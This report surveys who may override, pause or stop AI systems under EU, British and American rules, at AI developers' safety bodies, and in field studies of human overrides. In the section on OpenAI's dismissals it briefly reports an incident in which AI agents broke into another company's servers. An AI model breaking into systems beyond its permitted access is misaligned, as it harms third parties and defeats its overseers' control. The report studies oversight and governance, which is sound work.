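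### When the AI Act's rules apply

Most of the high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2, 2026. A few days before that date, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, citing delays in technical standards and in setting up national authorities. Articles 14 and 26 now apply from December 2, 2027 to the sensitive uses the Act lists, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already regulates. The 2028 date would apply to a European hospital's sepsis model if the model counted as a medical device that needs an outside assessment.

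The amended law also exempts many older systems. If a system was on the market or in service before the relevant date, the rules apply only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A private employer that installs ranking software in November 2027 could use it for years without having to give its recruiters any authority under the Act. Providers and deployers of older systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even if the design doesn't change.

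### When a human reviewer counts under the GDPR

The GDPR has applied since 2018, so for now it matters more to the recruiter than the AI Act does. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorized by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand that a human intervene and can contest the decision.

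An employer can avoid Article 22 by having a human take part in the decision. Joint guidelines on automated decision-making, which Europe's data protection authorities finalized in 2018, require this oversight to be meaningful rather than a token gesture. The person must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. If staff routinely apply the software's results without influencing them, the decision is still solely automated.

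In a December 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, the Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, went further and held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score when deciding whether to offer a contract. The agency's scoring may therefore fall under Article 22 if the lender's loan officers almost never depart from the score, even if they are allowed to.

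Managers can also make formal permission to override worthless. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a report from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, describes a Polish system that sorted unemployed people into three categories between 2014 and 2019 to decide how much support they received. Advisors had authority to override the categories, but according to the EDPS, some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. This left the advisors in those offices with only formal authority. An advisor whose manager has banned overrides would hardly meet the guidelines' test.

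In a checklist on human intervention, the EDPS (2026) recommends that organizations clearly define and document their oversight, and use more formal and fail-safe processes where the risk to people is high.

Article 22 of the GDPR covers individual decisions about people. A recruiter must be able to reverse a rejection, but the article doesn't require anyone to be able to pause the software that produced it. The GDPR also doesn't give this power to the data protection officer, whom many organizations must appoint to advise them and monitor their compliance.

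### The Uber judgment

In 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal had to decide whether review by Uber's employees was enough to keep its decisions from being solely automated. Uber had deactivated the accounts of drivers in Britain and Portugal over alleged fraud, which cut them off from work on the platform. Uber argued that its software only flagged suspicious activity, and that a specialist team then investigated and at least two employees had to agree before it deactivated an account. A lower court had accepted this argument in 2021 and found that the decisions were not solely automated.

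The appeal court disagreed and considered the employees' involvement little more than symbolic. Uber had not shown that they had any real influence on the outcome, and had not adequately explained their qualifications or knowledge. The court held that these were automated decisions with significant effects on the drivers, and that Uber had to give the drivers information about the logic behind the decisions.

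The lower court treated the two-person rule as evidence of human involvement, while the appeal court wanted evidence of what the two people had contributed. Records of flagged drivers whom the team had investigated and cleared would probably have helped Uber. The 2011 American bank guidance tested validators' influence in much the same way. The judgment has no direct bearing on who at Uber could have switched off the fraud software.

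### Meaningful human involvement in Britain

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with new provisions. A decision is now solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision depends on profiling (the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics). The Act does not mention the reviewer's authority or competence, and it lets the government specify by regulation what counts as meaningful.

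The Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, was more specific in AI guidance it issued before the Act. It said reviewers should have the authority and competence to go against the system's recommendation, and should weigh that recommendation against other factors instead of applying it routinely. If the regulator and the courts apply this approach to the new test, the test will differ little in practice from the European guidelines.

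Failing the test has milder consequences, though. The Act permits significant automated decisions in more circumstances than the GDPR does, except where they rely on sensitive data such as health records. The organization must tell the people affected about the decision and let them make their case, obtain human intervention and contest the result. A British employer therefore has less reason to give recruiters a say before the software rejects someone, since it can offer a human review afterwards.

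### The kill function for trading algorithms

A faulty trading algorithm can ruin a firm in less than an hour, as happened to Knight Capital, an American broker, in 2012. The EU's Delegated Regulation 2017/589, which has applied since January 2018, is therefore much more specific about emergencies. Article 12 requires an investment firm to have "kill functionality", the ability to cancel immediately any or all of its unexecuted orders at any or all of the trading venues it is connected to. The firm must also be able to trace each order to the algorithm and the trader, desk or client responsible, so that it can withdraw one algorithm's orders and leave the rest.

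Cancelling orders does not undo completed trades and may not prevent the algorithm from sending new orders. The regulation therefore separately requires firms to have arrangements for shutting down the algorithm or the whole trading system without disrupting the market. Firms need a policy on when to use the kill function and must review and test these arrangements every year.

Firms may combine switches with procedures instead of connecting all their systems to one button, according to *Kill functionality* (2017), an official answer by ESMA, the EU's securities markets regulator, to a question about Article 12. Whatever the setup, "a single decision of the investment firm" should be able to withdraw all orders, or any subset, immediately. A firm would fall short if its equities desk and its bond desk each had to agree to cancel their own orders. ESMA does not specify who makes the single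 decision. Two managers could presumably make it jointly, but the firm would then have to be sure of reaching both at once.

Article 2 requires compliance staff to have, at all times, either direct access to the kill function or contact with the people who have that access. They must also be in contact with whoever is responsible for each algorithm. These requirements cover access and communication, so a compliance officer who can telephone someone with access to the kill function does not necessarily have the right to order that person to use it. The regulation does require risk and compliance staff to have enough authority to challenge traders when an algorithm causes disorderly trading or there are suspicions of market abuse.

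The trader in charge and a risk control function that does not report to the trader must both monitor the trading algorithms in real time. They must receive alerts within five seconds of the event and take remedial action where necessary. Firms must also test their procedures for contacting staff outside trading hours, to ensure that people with enough authority can reach each other in an emergency. A bank with similar rules for its loan model would know whom to contact outside working hours.

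The regulation also specifies who may restart an algorithm. Firms must limit how many times an algorithm may repeat a strategy. When it reaches the limit, the system shuts itself down until "a designated staff member" re-enables it. The shutdown is automatic because a person might react too slowly, but restarting can wait for a human decision. Similarly, if a firm's automatic controls block an order, the firm may submit it only in exceptional circumstances, after the risk management function has verified it and a designated individual has authorized it.

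### What American guidance asks for

The most widely known American text is the AI Risk Management Framework, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, published in January 2023. Its item Manage 2.4 recommends that organizations have mechanisms to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" AI systems whose performance or outcomes are inconsistent with their intended use. It also recommends that they assign responsibility for doing so and make sure that people understand it. The item covers both the means of stopping a system and the authority to use them, but each organization chooses who holds them. The framework is voluntary unless a contract or law requires a company to follow it.

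In April 2025 the White House Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-25-21 on federal agencies' use of AI. It sets minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies must ensure suitable human oversight and intervention, train the people who operate the system and, where practicable, provide a fail-safe that limits serious harm. If a high-impact use does not meet these practices, the agency must safely discontinue it.

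Memorandum M-25-21 does not specify which official orders the discontinuation of a non-compliant system. An agency's chief AI officer can prevent the discontinuation by waiving a minimum practice for that particular system, after giving reasons in writing. The memorandum binds most executive agencies but not private companies, and it excludes national security systems. It gives members of the public no right to sue if an agency leaves a non-compliant system running.

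### Which texts name who may act

The trading regulation is the most precise about who holds authority, because it distinguishes the people who watch an algorithm, those who have access to the kill function and the person who restarts the system. The AI Act comes second because it covers both single outputs and stopping the system, but it leaves the deployer to divide the authority. The GDPR and its guidelines describe the reviewer's authority well, but only over one decision at a time, and the British Act leaves even that description to guidance. M-25-21 could rank above both data protection laws, since it requires agencies to stop using some systems, but it ranks below them here because the only officer it singles out is the one who may grant a waiver. NIST's framework ranks last.

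| Text, from most to least precise | Who may change one output | Who may stop the system | Who may restart it | Is it binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delegated Regulation 2017/589 | A designated individual may release a blocked order after a check by risk management | The firm, by a single decision; monitoring staff must take remedial action | A designated staff member, after an automatic shutdown | Yes, for investment firms |
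| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Overseers with competence, training and authority | Overseers must have a stop function; the deployer must suspend use when a risk appears | Nobody named | Yes, from December 2027 at the earliest |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Under the guidelines, a reviewer with authority and competence to change the decision | Nobody named | Nobody named | Yes, but the guidelines are not |
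| Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | A person with meaningful involvement; the regulator's guidance adds authority and competence | Nobody named | Nobody named | Yes, but the guidance is not |
| OMB memorandum M-25-21 | Nobody named | The agency | Nobody named | Yes, for most federal agencies |
| NIST framework, Manage 2.4 | Whoever the organization chooses | Whoever the organization chooses | Nobody named | No |

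## Who holds the authority inside organizations today?

Most of these rules leave each organization to decide who may stop a model. There is little evidence of what organizations have decided, because surveys usually cover who is accountable for AI or whether a policy exists, and rarely cover who may switch a system off. Accounts by people who work in AI governance provide some of the missing evidence, and some AI developers publish policies on who decides about their models.

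### What staff know about stopping AI

ISACA, a professional association for people who audit, secure and govern information technology, polled more than 3,400 such people worldwide for its 2026 AI Pulse Poll and released some of the results in March (ISACA, 2026). When asked how quickly they could halt an AI system because of a security incident, 56% of respondents did not know, 32% believed they could do it within an hour, and 7% expected to need longer. When asked who would ultimately be responsible if an AI system caused harm or a serious error, 28% named the board or executives, the most common answer, while 18% named the chief information or technology officer and 13% the chief information security officer. A fifth did not know.

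In the full results, published in ISACA's *Global survey of 3,400+ digital trust professionals reveals gaps in policy* (2026), 39% of respondents did not know whether their organization had a documented process for shutting down or overriding AI systems. ISACA's *The AI Security Gap* reports that only 12% said their organization had such a process and tested it regularly. If both figures come from the same question, as the wording suggests, 12 of every 61 respondents who knew the answer, or about 20%, reported a regularly tested process.

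These figures describe what people know, which may differ from what their organizations can do. An auditor who doesn't know how long a shutdown would take may work for a company where nobody could manage one, or for one where the engineer on duty could do it in two minutes. ISACA (2026) conflated knowledge with capability in a release about its 681 European respondents. It reported that 59% did not know how fast they could halt a system and 21% said they could do it within half an hour. ISACA suggested that at most organizations a faulty system could therefore run unchecked for more than half an hour. The answers don't support this, because about three-quarters of the respondents outside the 21% had only said that they did not know.

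The question about responsibility has a different weakness, because it concerns who would answer for harm, and a board can be responsible for a failure that only an engineer could have stopped. In its releases, ISACA gives no response rate and does not explain how it found its respondents, several of whom may work for the same employer. ISACA sells training and credentials in AI governance, so it has a commercial interest in reporting that governance is poor.

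Still, the respondents were auditors, security specialists and privacy staff, the kind of people an organization would call during an incident. If they first had to find out who can halt the system, they would respond more slowly. The poll is reasonable evidence that many organizations have not told these staff how to stop AI, but it is weak evidence that nobody there can stop it.

ISACA also asked how humans oversee individual AI actions. Among all respondents, 36% said that humans approve most AI-generated actions before they take effect, 26% that humans review a selection afterwards, and 11% that humans step in only when something alerts them. Another 20% did not know. Approvers can override an action before it does harm, but the releases include no figures on how often they refuse.

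### Accountability in British finance and American hospitals

The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates how British financial companies treat customers and markets, survey firms instead of individuals, so a large employer counts only once. The Bank's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) covers 118 firms, including 50 classed as UK banks. Of the firms using AI, 84% had someone accountable for their overall AI framework. Accountability for particular uses of AI was more spread out, with executives holding it at 72% of firms, developers and data scientists at 64%, and business users at 57%. Most firms reported at least three accountable people or bodies.

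Sharing accountability can make sense. A bank's data scientists might answer for the accuracy of a loan model, while the head of lending answers for how loan officers use it. In an emergency, though, each may assume the other will act. The survey measured accountability but did not establish which of the accountable people could pause a model. Some might struggle to judge whether to pause it, since 46% of firms said they only partly understood the AI they used, largely because they had bought it from outside suppliers.

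DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 196 firms responded to the regulators' survey and 105 completed the full questionnaire. Of those 105, 94% had firm-wide AI policies, principles or standards, but only about half reported ongoing monitoring and about half reported periodic reviews. A bank manager with an undisputed right to pause a loan model can't use that right in time if nobody is watching the model. The regulators cautioned that the results describe the participating firms and are not a comprehensive assessment. Firms that volunteer for a long questionnaire about AI may well be better organized than the rest.

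That same month, the FCA published its first detailed paper on AI in financial services. Wraight (2026) reports in *Data Quality for AI Governance* that the FCA found weak oversight, unclear accountability and gaps in monitoring. British rules may have contributed to the unclear accountability. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the regime that assigns duties to senior managers at financial firms prescribes no responsibility for AI, so each firm decides who is accountable. The senior manager for model risk required by SS1/23 may fill this gap at some banks, but a bank can use an AI tool for months before anyone decides that it counts as a model.

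The best American hospital data have a similar limit, in that they do not identify who could switch a model off. *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues, 2025) analyzed 2,425 hospitals' answers to a 2023 national survey. About 65% used predictive models. Of these, 61% had checked a model's accuracy on their own patients and 44% had checked for bias. Hospitals with more money were more likely to have done these checks. The results suggest that at roughly four in ten of the hospitals using predictive models, whoever had the right to switch a model off lacked local evidence on accuracy. Without that evidence, it is hard to justify a pause to colleagues who like the alerts.

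### Advice without the power to stop

Joseph Wallace runs AI and data governance at the American software company Adobe. In *The Real Question to Ask About AI Governance*, published in MIT Sloan Management Review in June 2026, Wallace describes ethics officers, data governance councils and responsible-AI teams as necessary "but merely advisory". They can flag a problem, recommend a response and escalate it. At most large companies, Wallace writes, the decision to stop a model generally belongs to someone whose main job is to ship products and meet revenue targets, and who has every incentive to treat a warning as an afterthought.

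Adobe gives every AI system a named owner. A central steering committee sits above the owners and reports to the company's trust and security organization, not to the product team. Wallace considers this reporting line the key design choice because it means the person who can refuse doesn't work for the person who benefits from approval. American bank supervisors had a similar aim in 2011 when they asked for validators with no stake in whether a model was approved.

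Wallace advises other companies to give their governance function explicit authority to stop a deployment, but describes Adobe's committee as having "escalation authority". That could mean the committee can decide cases that others bring to it, or only that it can refer them to more senior people. It isn't clear from the article who would prevail if an owner and the committee disagreed about a harmful model.

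Wallace gives no data for the article's claims about other companies and has an interest in governance staff getting more power. Wallace also overstates what the law requires, expecting regulators who enforce the EU AI Act to want a named person, although Article 26 doesn't specify who inside a company may suspend a system. Still, Wallace's description of advisory staff matches what several groups of researchers heard from such staff some years earlier.

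Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2021) interviewed 26 practitioners from 19 organizations for *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality*. Much of the practitioners' work was reactive, as companies tended to call on them after bad publicity or outside pressure. Companies also assessed this work with measures designed for ordinary products. A team that arrives after launch has more difficulty arguing that a product should be stopped, because stopping it by then causes the kind of loss that Aghion and Tirole described.

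For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues interviewed 25 people whose job was to bring ethics into product development at technology companies. Launches took priority over their concerns, and the companies rewarded progress on metrics that captured ethical problems poorly. These employees couldn't order a pause themselves, so they needed product managers' goodwill. Frequent reorganizations broke up the working relationships they relied on, and they had to earn that goodwill again each time. The researchers found that people who raised ethical problems took a considerable personal risk, particularly if they came from marginalized backgrounds.

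Software engineers have more direct access to the controls, but they may not be much freer to use them. Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023), in *It's about Power*, surveyed 115 people and interviewed 21 about ethical concerns in their own software work. Respondents often recognized problems they lacked the power to resolve. Their employers' incentives and their own insecure circumstances limited what they could do. Widder and colleagues concluded that teaching engineers to spot ethical problems would achieve little unless engineers also gained the power to act on them.

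The three studies used small samples of people willing to talk, who may have been more frustrated than their colleagues. The researchers did their fieldwork before most companies had adopted generative AI. The interviews show how advisers lose arguments inside a company, but not how often this happens or how many companies have since given their advisers a veto.

### When central review becomes a bottleneck

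One response is to give a central committee the power to refuse. In March 2026, van der Meulen, Jewer and Levallet described in *Minimum Viable Governance for Generative AI* how this went wrong at a global financial company they call FinCo, where they had interviewed 17 leaders in 2025.

After generative AI tools appeared in late 2022, FinCo's employees began using unapproved ones to draft messages to clients and summarize reports. Executives were alarmed and had the company write principles for responsible AI. The board asked for a comprehensive policy, which took close to a year and involved hundreds of people. FinCo also set up review committees with clear decision rights. Regional committees met monthly to review low- and medium-risk proposals, and a corporate committee reviewed high-risk ones quarterly.

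The committees could not keep up, and one low-risk prototype that used no sensitive data waited six months for approval. FinCo had built a secure internal chatbot, FinGPT, so that staff could experiment safely, but staff needed permission from both the legal team and a committee to open it. Committee members focused on risk consistently outnumbered those who argued for new uses. Frustrated teams went back to unapproved tools, and vendors began pitching directly to business leaders who were making no progress through official channels. Unapproved use became more widespread than it had been before the committees existed, and the board ordered a redesign.

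FinCo's problem was getting permission to start using AI, and van der Meulen and colleagues do not describe who could stop a system already running. But FinCo's committees approved AI too slowly, which probably reduced the share of AI use that anyone in authority could have stopped, because a committee can't pause a tool it has never heard of.

The briefing recommends matching the review to the risk. Another highly regulated organization reserved full committee review for high-risk proposals. Medium-risk projects could go ahead on platforms with preset controls, and teams with low-risk projects could proceed on their own with approved tools. The organization later revisited projects in case their risk had grown. Van der Meulen and colleagues suggest that when platforms enforce controls and flag anomalies, committees can approve less in advance and monitor more, "intervening as needed".

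Lighter approval would make the right to pause more important, because more systems would start without senior review. The briefing does not specify who should intervene, so a company that adopts this approach has good reason to decide beforehand who may pause a system and on what evidence.

The FinCo account covers one company and relies on its leaders' memories. The briefing omits the number of unapproved tools before and after the committees, and how many of the delayed proposals deserved to be delayed. Six months is too long for a harmless prototype, but a quarterly review may be tolerable for a system that would decide who gets a mortgage.

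### Who decides at AI developers

A developer that runs its own models is both provider and deployer, so it can pause or withdraw a model without a supplier's help. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each published a safety framework that sets out who decides whether a model is safe enough to release. They revise these documents often, so the date of each version matters.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers risks of severe harm, such as help with making biological weapons. Under the April 2025 version, a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff reviews the evidence on a model and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone they designate, then decides whether to release the model and what remaining risk to accept. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review the decision, and the board may reverse it. OpenAI's leadership appoints the advisory group's members,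 so the members depend on the people they advise.

OpenAI announced in September 2024 that its Safety and Security Committee had the formal authority to delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. In November 2025 the committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, declined to tell the Associated Press whether it had ever halted one. Without a record of releases the committee has delayed or changed, outsiders can't tell whether it has never needed to use its power or has been unable to.

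OpenAI's history shows how much a board's real authority can differ from its formal authority. In November 2023 the board exercised its right to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and Altman was back within five days. Although the dispute was not about stopping a particular model, a board that wanted to reverse a popular release would face the same staff, who have a stake in the company's success and could leave for a competitor.

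At Anthropic, under the May 2025 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, staff prepared reports on what a model could do and how well the company's safeguards worked. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decided together whether to deploy the model. Before deploying it, they had to inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that elects some of the directors. The officer also had to tell the board promptly about policy breaches that posed a serious risk.

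On a natural reading, both people had to agree, which would have given the officer a veto. But the officer was not independent in the way a bank's control function is supposed to be. Anthropic had given the role to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer. A co-founder has more standing to refuse than a mid-level compliance manager, but also more to gain from a successful release.

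Under the February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, "appropriate" corporate governance bodies had to approve the response plan once a model came close to a dangerous level of capability. The examples given were two DeepMind councils, one for the safety of advanced AI and one for responsibility and safety, and a Google compliance council for trust and safety. The framework did not divide the decision among them, name an official who could break a deadlock, or give a role to the board of Alphabet, Google's parent company.

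| Framework | Who recommends | Who decides | Who may overrule | What the board does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Safety Advisory Group | The chief executive or a designated person | The board | Reviews decisions through a committee and may reverse them |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Staff who prepare the reports | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Nobody named | Learns of a decision to deploy before it takes effect |
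| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Nobody named | One or more internal councils | Nobody named | Not mentioned |

All three frameworks mainly cover decisions before release, when there is time to write a report. They give less detail on who may pause or roll back a model that millions of people are already using. Somebody at OpenAI evidently can, since the company rolled back a ChatGPT update within days in April 2025, but the Preparedness Framework doesn't identify that person.

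### The dismissals at OpenAI

Below the top level, safety staff at these companies mostly influence decisions by testing models and reporting what they find. Wallace says a person needs job security, among other things, to tell a meeting that a model must be shut down. Job security also matters to people who can only warn others.

On October 9, 2026, OpenAI said it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026), an Associated Press report, gives both sides' accounts. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three violated clear policies on handling sensitive information, but it did not explain in more detail what they had done. The company denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out, and said it could not do its work "without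 a high degree of trust".

The researchers rejected this account in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups and in public posts. Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate a July incident in which OpenAI's AI agents broke into the servers of another company, Hugging Face. Korbak said that talking to METR was part of his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring and, according to the letter, had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

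Chan's report doesn't describe any of the three trying to stop a model, so the case isn't direct evidence about the right to do so. The public facts also don't settle which side is right. A company may legitimately punish employees, including safety staff, for leaking confidential material. It would be much more worrying if OpenAI had dismissed people for giving an outside investigator information the investigator needed.

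The researchers fear that what OpenAI has said about the dismissals, inside and outside the company, has discouraged staff from disagreeing openly about safety. That could happen even if OpenAI's account is accurate. Employees who don't know exactly what the three shared can't tell what they are allowed to share, so the safest response is to share less. The chief executive and the board would then make decisions based on weaker warnings. The letter urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let third-party safety monitors work inside the company.

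### Promised safety teams and auditors

Outside scrutiny may soon become more common. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026). The agreement implements the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026.

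An outside auditor could check, for example, whether a developer followed its safety advisers' recommendations and whether its emergency shutdown works. If the auditor finds a fault, someone inside the company must still be willing and allowed to act on it. A new safety team would have the authority to act only if the company granted it, and could otherwise end up in the advisory position Wallace describes.

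Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. They could require each company to name the person who may pause a model and the person who may restart it, and to protect both from dismissal for using that authority in good faith.

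## Do results improve when staff may override single outputs?

An outside auditor can check whether a company lets its staff override an AI system's outputs. Finding out whether overrides improve the company's results is harder, because staff correct some of the system's mistakes but also spoil some outputs that were right.

### When overriding pays

Suppose a bank's loan model recommends accepting or rejecting each applicant, and loan officers may reverse the recommendation. A share e of the recommendations is wrong. The officers reject wrong recommendations with probability h and right ones with probability f. Each correction gains the bank G, and each spoiled recommendation costs it L. Compared with following the model every time, the net gain per case is

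e·h·G − (1 − e)·f·L.

Suppose the model is wrong 5% of the time, the officers catch 60% of its mistakes, and G and L both equal 1. The corrections are then worth 0.03 per case. If the officers also reject 5% of the right recommendations, they lose 0.0475 per case, for a net result of −0.0175. The bank would then do better to forbid overrides, even though its officers catch most of the mistakes. If they reject only 2% of the right recommendations, the net result is +0.011. Overrides break even when the officers reject about 3.2% of the right recommendations.

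A more accurate model makes a broad right to override harder to justify, because staff have fewer mistakes to catch and more correct outputs to wrongly reject. With a model that is wrong 20% of the time, the same officers could reject 15% of the correct recommendations and still break even. With one that is wrong 1% of the time, they could reject only 0.6%, or about one in 165. The remaining mistakes may also be harder to spot, which would lower h. A bank that improves its model without changing its override policy may start to lose money on overrides.

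The formula also gives a test that doesn't require knowing e or h. Overrides help on balance if the share that are right exceeds L/(G + L), which is half when G and L are equal. In the example, 39% of overrides are right when f is 5%, and 61% when f is 2%.

The error rate that matters is the one for the kind of output being overridden, which may differ greatly from the model's overall error rate. At best, about one in 21 of the sepsis alerts that Wong and colleagues studied was followed by sepsis within 12 hours. If a doctor dismisses 60% of the false alerts and 5% of the true ones, the dismissals do more good than harm unless missing a true case is more than 240 times as harmful as following up a false alert. Almost any hospital should therefore let doctors dismiss these alerts, even if it trusts the model's low scores.

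The formula leaves out the time staff spend reviewing outputs. It also assumes that rejecting a wrong output produces a right one, which is true of yes-or-no decisions but not of a treatment plan with a dozen alternatives.

### Field studies of older tools

The most direct way to measure the value of overrides is to randomly allow them in some places and forbid them in others. *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) describes an experiment that did roughly this at a retailer of replacement car parts. The retailer's software flagged parts for removal from particular stores, and its merchants could decide to keep them. For each of about 4,400 parts, the retailer followed the software in 15% of the stores and the merchants in the rest. The merchants' overrides reduced profitability by 5.77%.

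Overrides raised profits on car parts whose sales were still growing and lowered them on mature and declining ones. This is likely because a new part has little sales history for software to learn from, while a merchant may know which cars will soon need it.

Results were also poor in hiring. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) studied 15 firms that introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. The test rated each applicant green, yellow or red, but managers could hire whomever they preferred. The study counted an exception whenever a manager hired a lower-rated applicant over a higher-rated one. After the test was introduced, 445 managers hired about 91,000 people and, on average, made 22% of the possible exceptions.

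Managers who made more exceptions to the test's recommendations hired people who left sooner. An exception rate one standard deviation higher was associated with 6% to 7% shorter tenure. This mattered because half of the workers who left did so within 99 days, and the firms had paid for weeks of training. The test lengthened tenure by about 26% at locations with an average exception rate, but only about 9% at locations one standard deviation above it. In the firms that recorded output per hour, Hoffman and colleagues found no sign that managers were accepting shorter tenure in return for more productive workers.

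The study was not an experiment, since nobody assigned managers to make more or fewer exceptions. Its results suggest that frequent exceptions were often mistakes, but they don't show that a firm would have gained by banning exceptions altogether.

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, examined 37,855 bail cases in a large American city between 2016 and 2020. A simple points-based tool recommended releasing or detaining each defendant before trial, and 62 judges could override it. They overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of those to detain, or 18% overall.

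To separate skill from leniency, the researchers compared each judge's results with those the tool would have achieved if it had released the same share of defendants. The judges' decisions raised the rate of misconduct (a missed court date or a new arrest) by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the tool, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% did no better than if they had chosen their overrides at random.

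### What better overrides had in common

The judges who outperformed the tool overrode it for defendants who looked similar on paper to those in the other judges' overrides. They also overrode it about as often, so a court could not have told the two groups apart by override rate alone. Angelova and colleagues attribute the difference in performance to how judges used information the tool lacked. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to defendants' mental health, substance abuse and finances, while the others gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also overreacted to vivid events. After hearing the case of a defendant arrested for a serious violent offense while on release, they became more likely to detain other defendants the tool rated low-risk.

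Extra information helps only if the person knows which parts of it matter. Although the hiring managers had interviewed the applicants, many of the managers made worse choices than they would have by following the test.

Overrides can also limit the damage when a model malfunctions. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, hotline staff use a risk score from 1 to 20 to help them decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. After the county introduced the score in 2016, a technical fault made some families' scores wrong. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) used 11,802 referrals to examine whether staff had followed the incorrect scores.

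When the tool showed a score of 11 to 15, staff investigated almost 60% of the cases in which the score was too low, compared with about 30% of the others. The investigations supported their judgment, because social workers offered services to more than half of the investigated families whose scores were too low and to 15% of the other investigated families in that range. Staff could listen to the call and look up the family's correct records. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed, which newer colleagues may not have done.

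Staff were worse at spotting scores that were too high. If the tool flagged a case for mandatory investigation, they needed a supervisor's approval to drop it. They dropped 43% of the cases that the tool had flagged by mistake, but also about a third of those it had flagged correctly. If every correct flag had deserved an investigation, and G and L were equal, overriding at those rates would have improved results overall only if at least roughly two in five flags were wrong. But staff were supposed to consider more than the score, so some of the flags they rejected may have been calculated correctly but still been poor reasons to investigate.

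The possibility of a malfunction is a reason to allow overrides even if they slightly worsen results on normal days, but only if malfunctions are frequent enough. Suppose the bank's loan model is wrong 5% of the time normally and 50% of the time when a data feed breaks. If officers catch 60% of its mistakes and reject 5% of its right recommendations, their overrides add 1.75 errors per 100 cases on a normal day and remove 27.5 on a bad one. Overrides therefore reduce total errors only if more than about one day in 17 is bad, and a model that breaks that often needs someone with the right to pause it.

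### What has changed with newer AI

Most of the tools in these studies were simple scores, far less capable than current AI. More recently, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from just over 100 experimental studies, mostly on AI that was not generative. On average, people and AI together did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. The combination did better than either alone where people were more accurate than the AI, and worse than the AI alone where the AI was more accurate. This pattern fits the formula, because an accurate AI leaves few mistakes to catch.

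The same researchers updated this work in October 2026, using AI agents to find and read papers on generative AI. In *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), people with AI outperformed people without it by 0.53 standard deviations, across 1,955 results from 420 papers. But they fell short of either people alone or AI alone, whichever did better, by 0.35 standard deviations. The margins of error for this shortfall and the earlier one overlap, so it may not have grown. Both estimates may also be somewhat too large, because picking the better performer after the fact favors whichever side was lucky.

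Only 171 of the 1,955 results came from experiments that also tested the AI alone. The rest can show whether people benefit from having AI, but an employer deciding whether to let staff override it needs to know whether staff and AI together do better than the AI alone. Results also varied widely between experiments, so the average is a poor guide to any one workplace. People and AI did better together when they handled different parts of a task, though other features of those experiments could explain this.

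In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered dermatology questions alone, then saw an AI assistant's answer with its sources and could revise their own. Over 736 decisions, their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 of their own mistakes but changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

By that measure the assistant was a success, but the study's counts imply that it was right in about 87.5% of the decisions, so the physicians would have scored almost five percentage points higher by accepting every answer. They ended up right in about 31 of the 92 cases where the assistant was wrong (h = 34%) and wrong in about 67 of the 644 where it was right (f = 10%). The break-even value of f was just under 5%.

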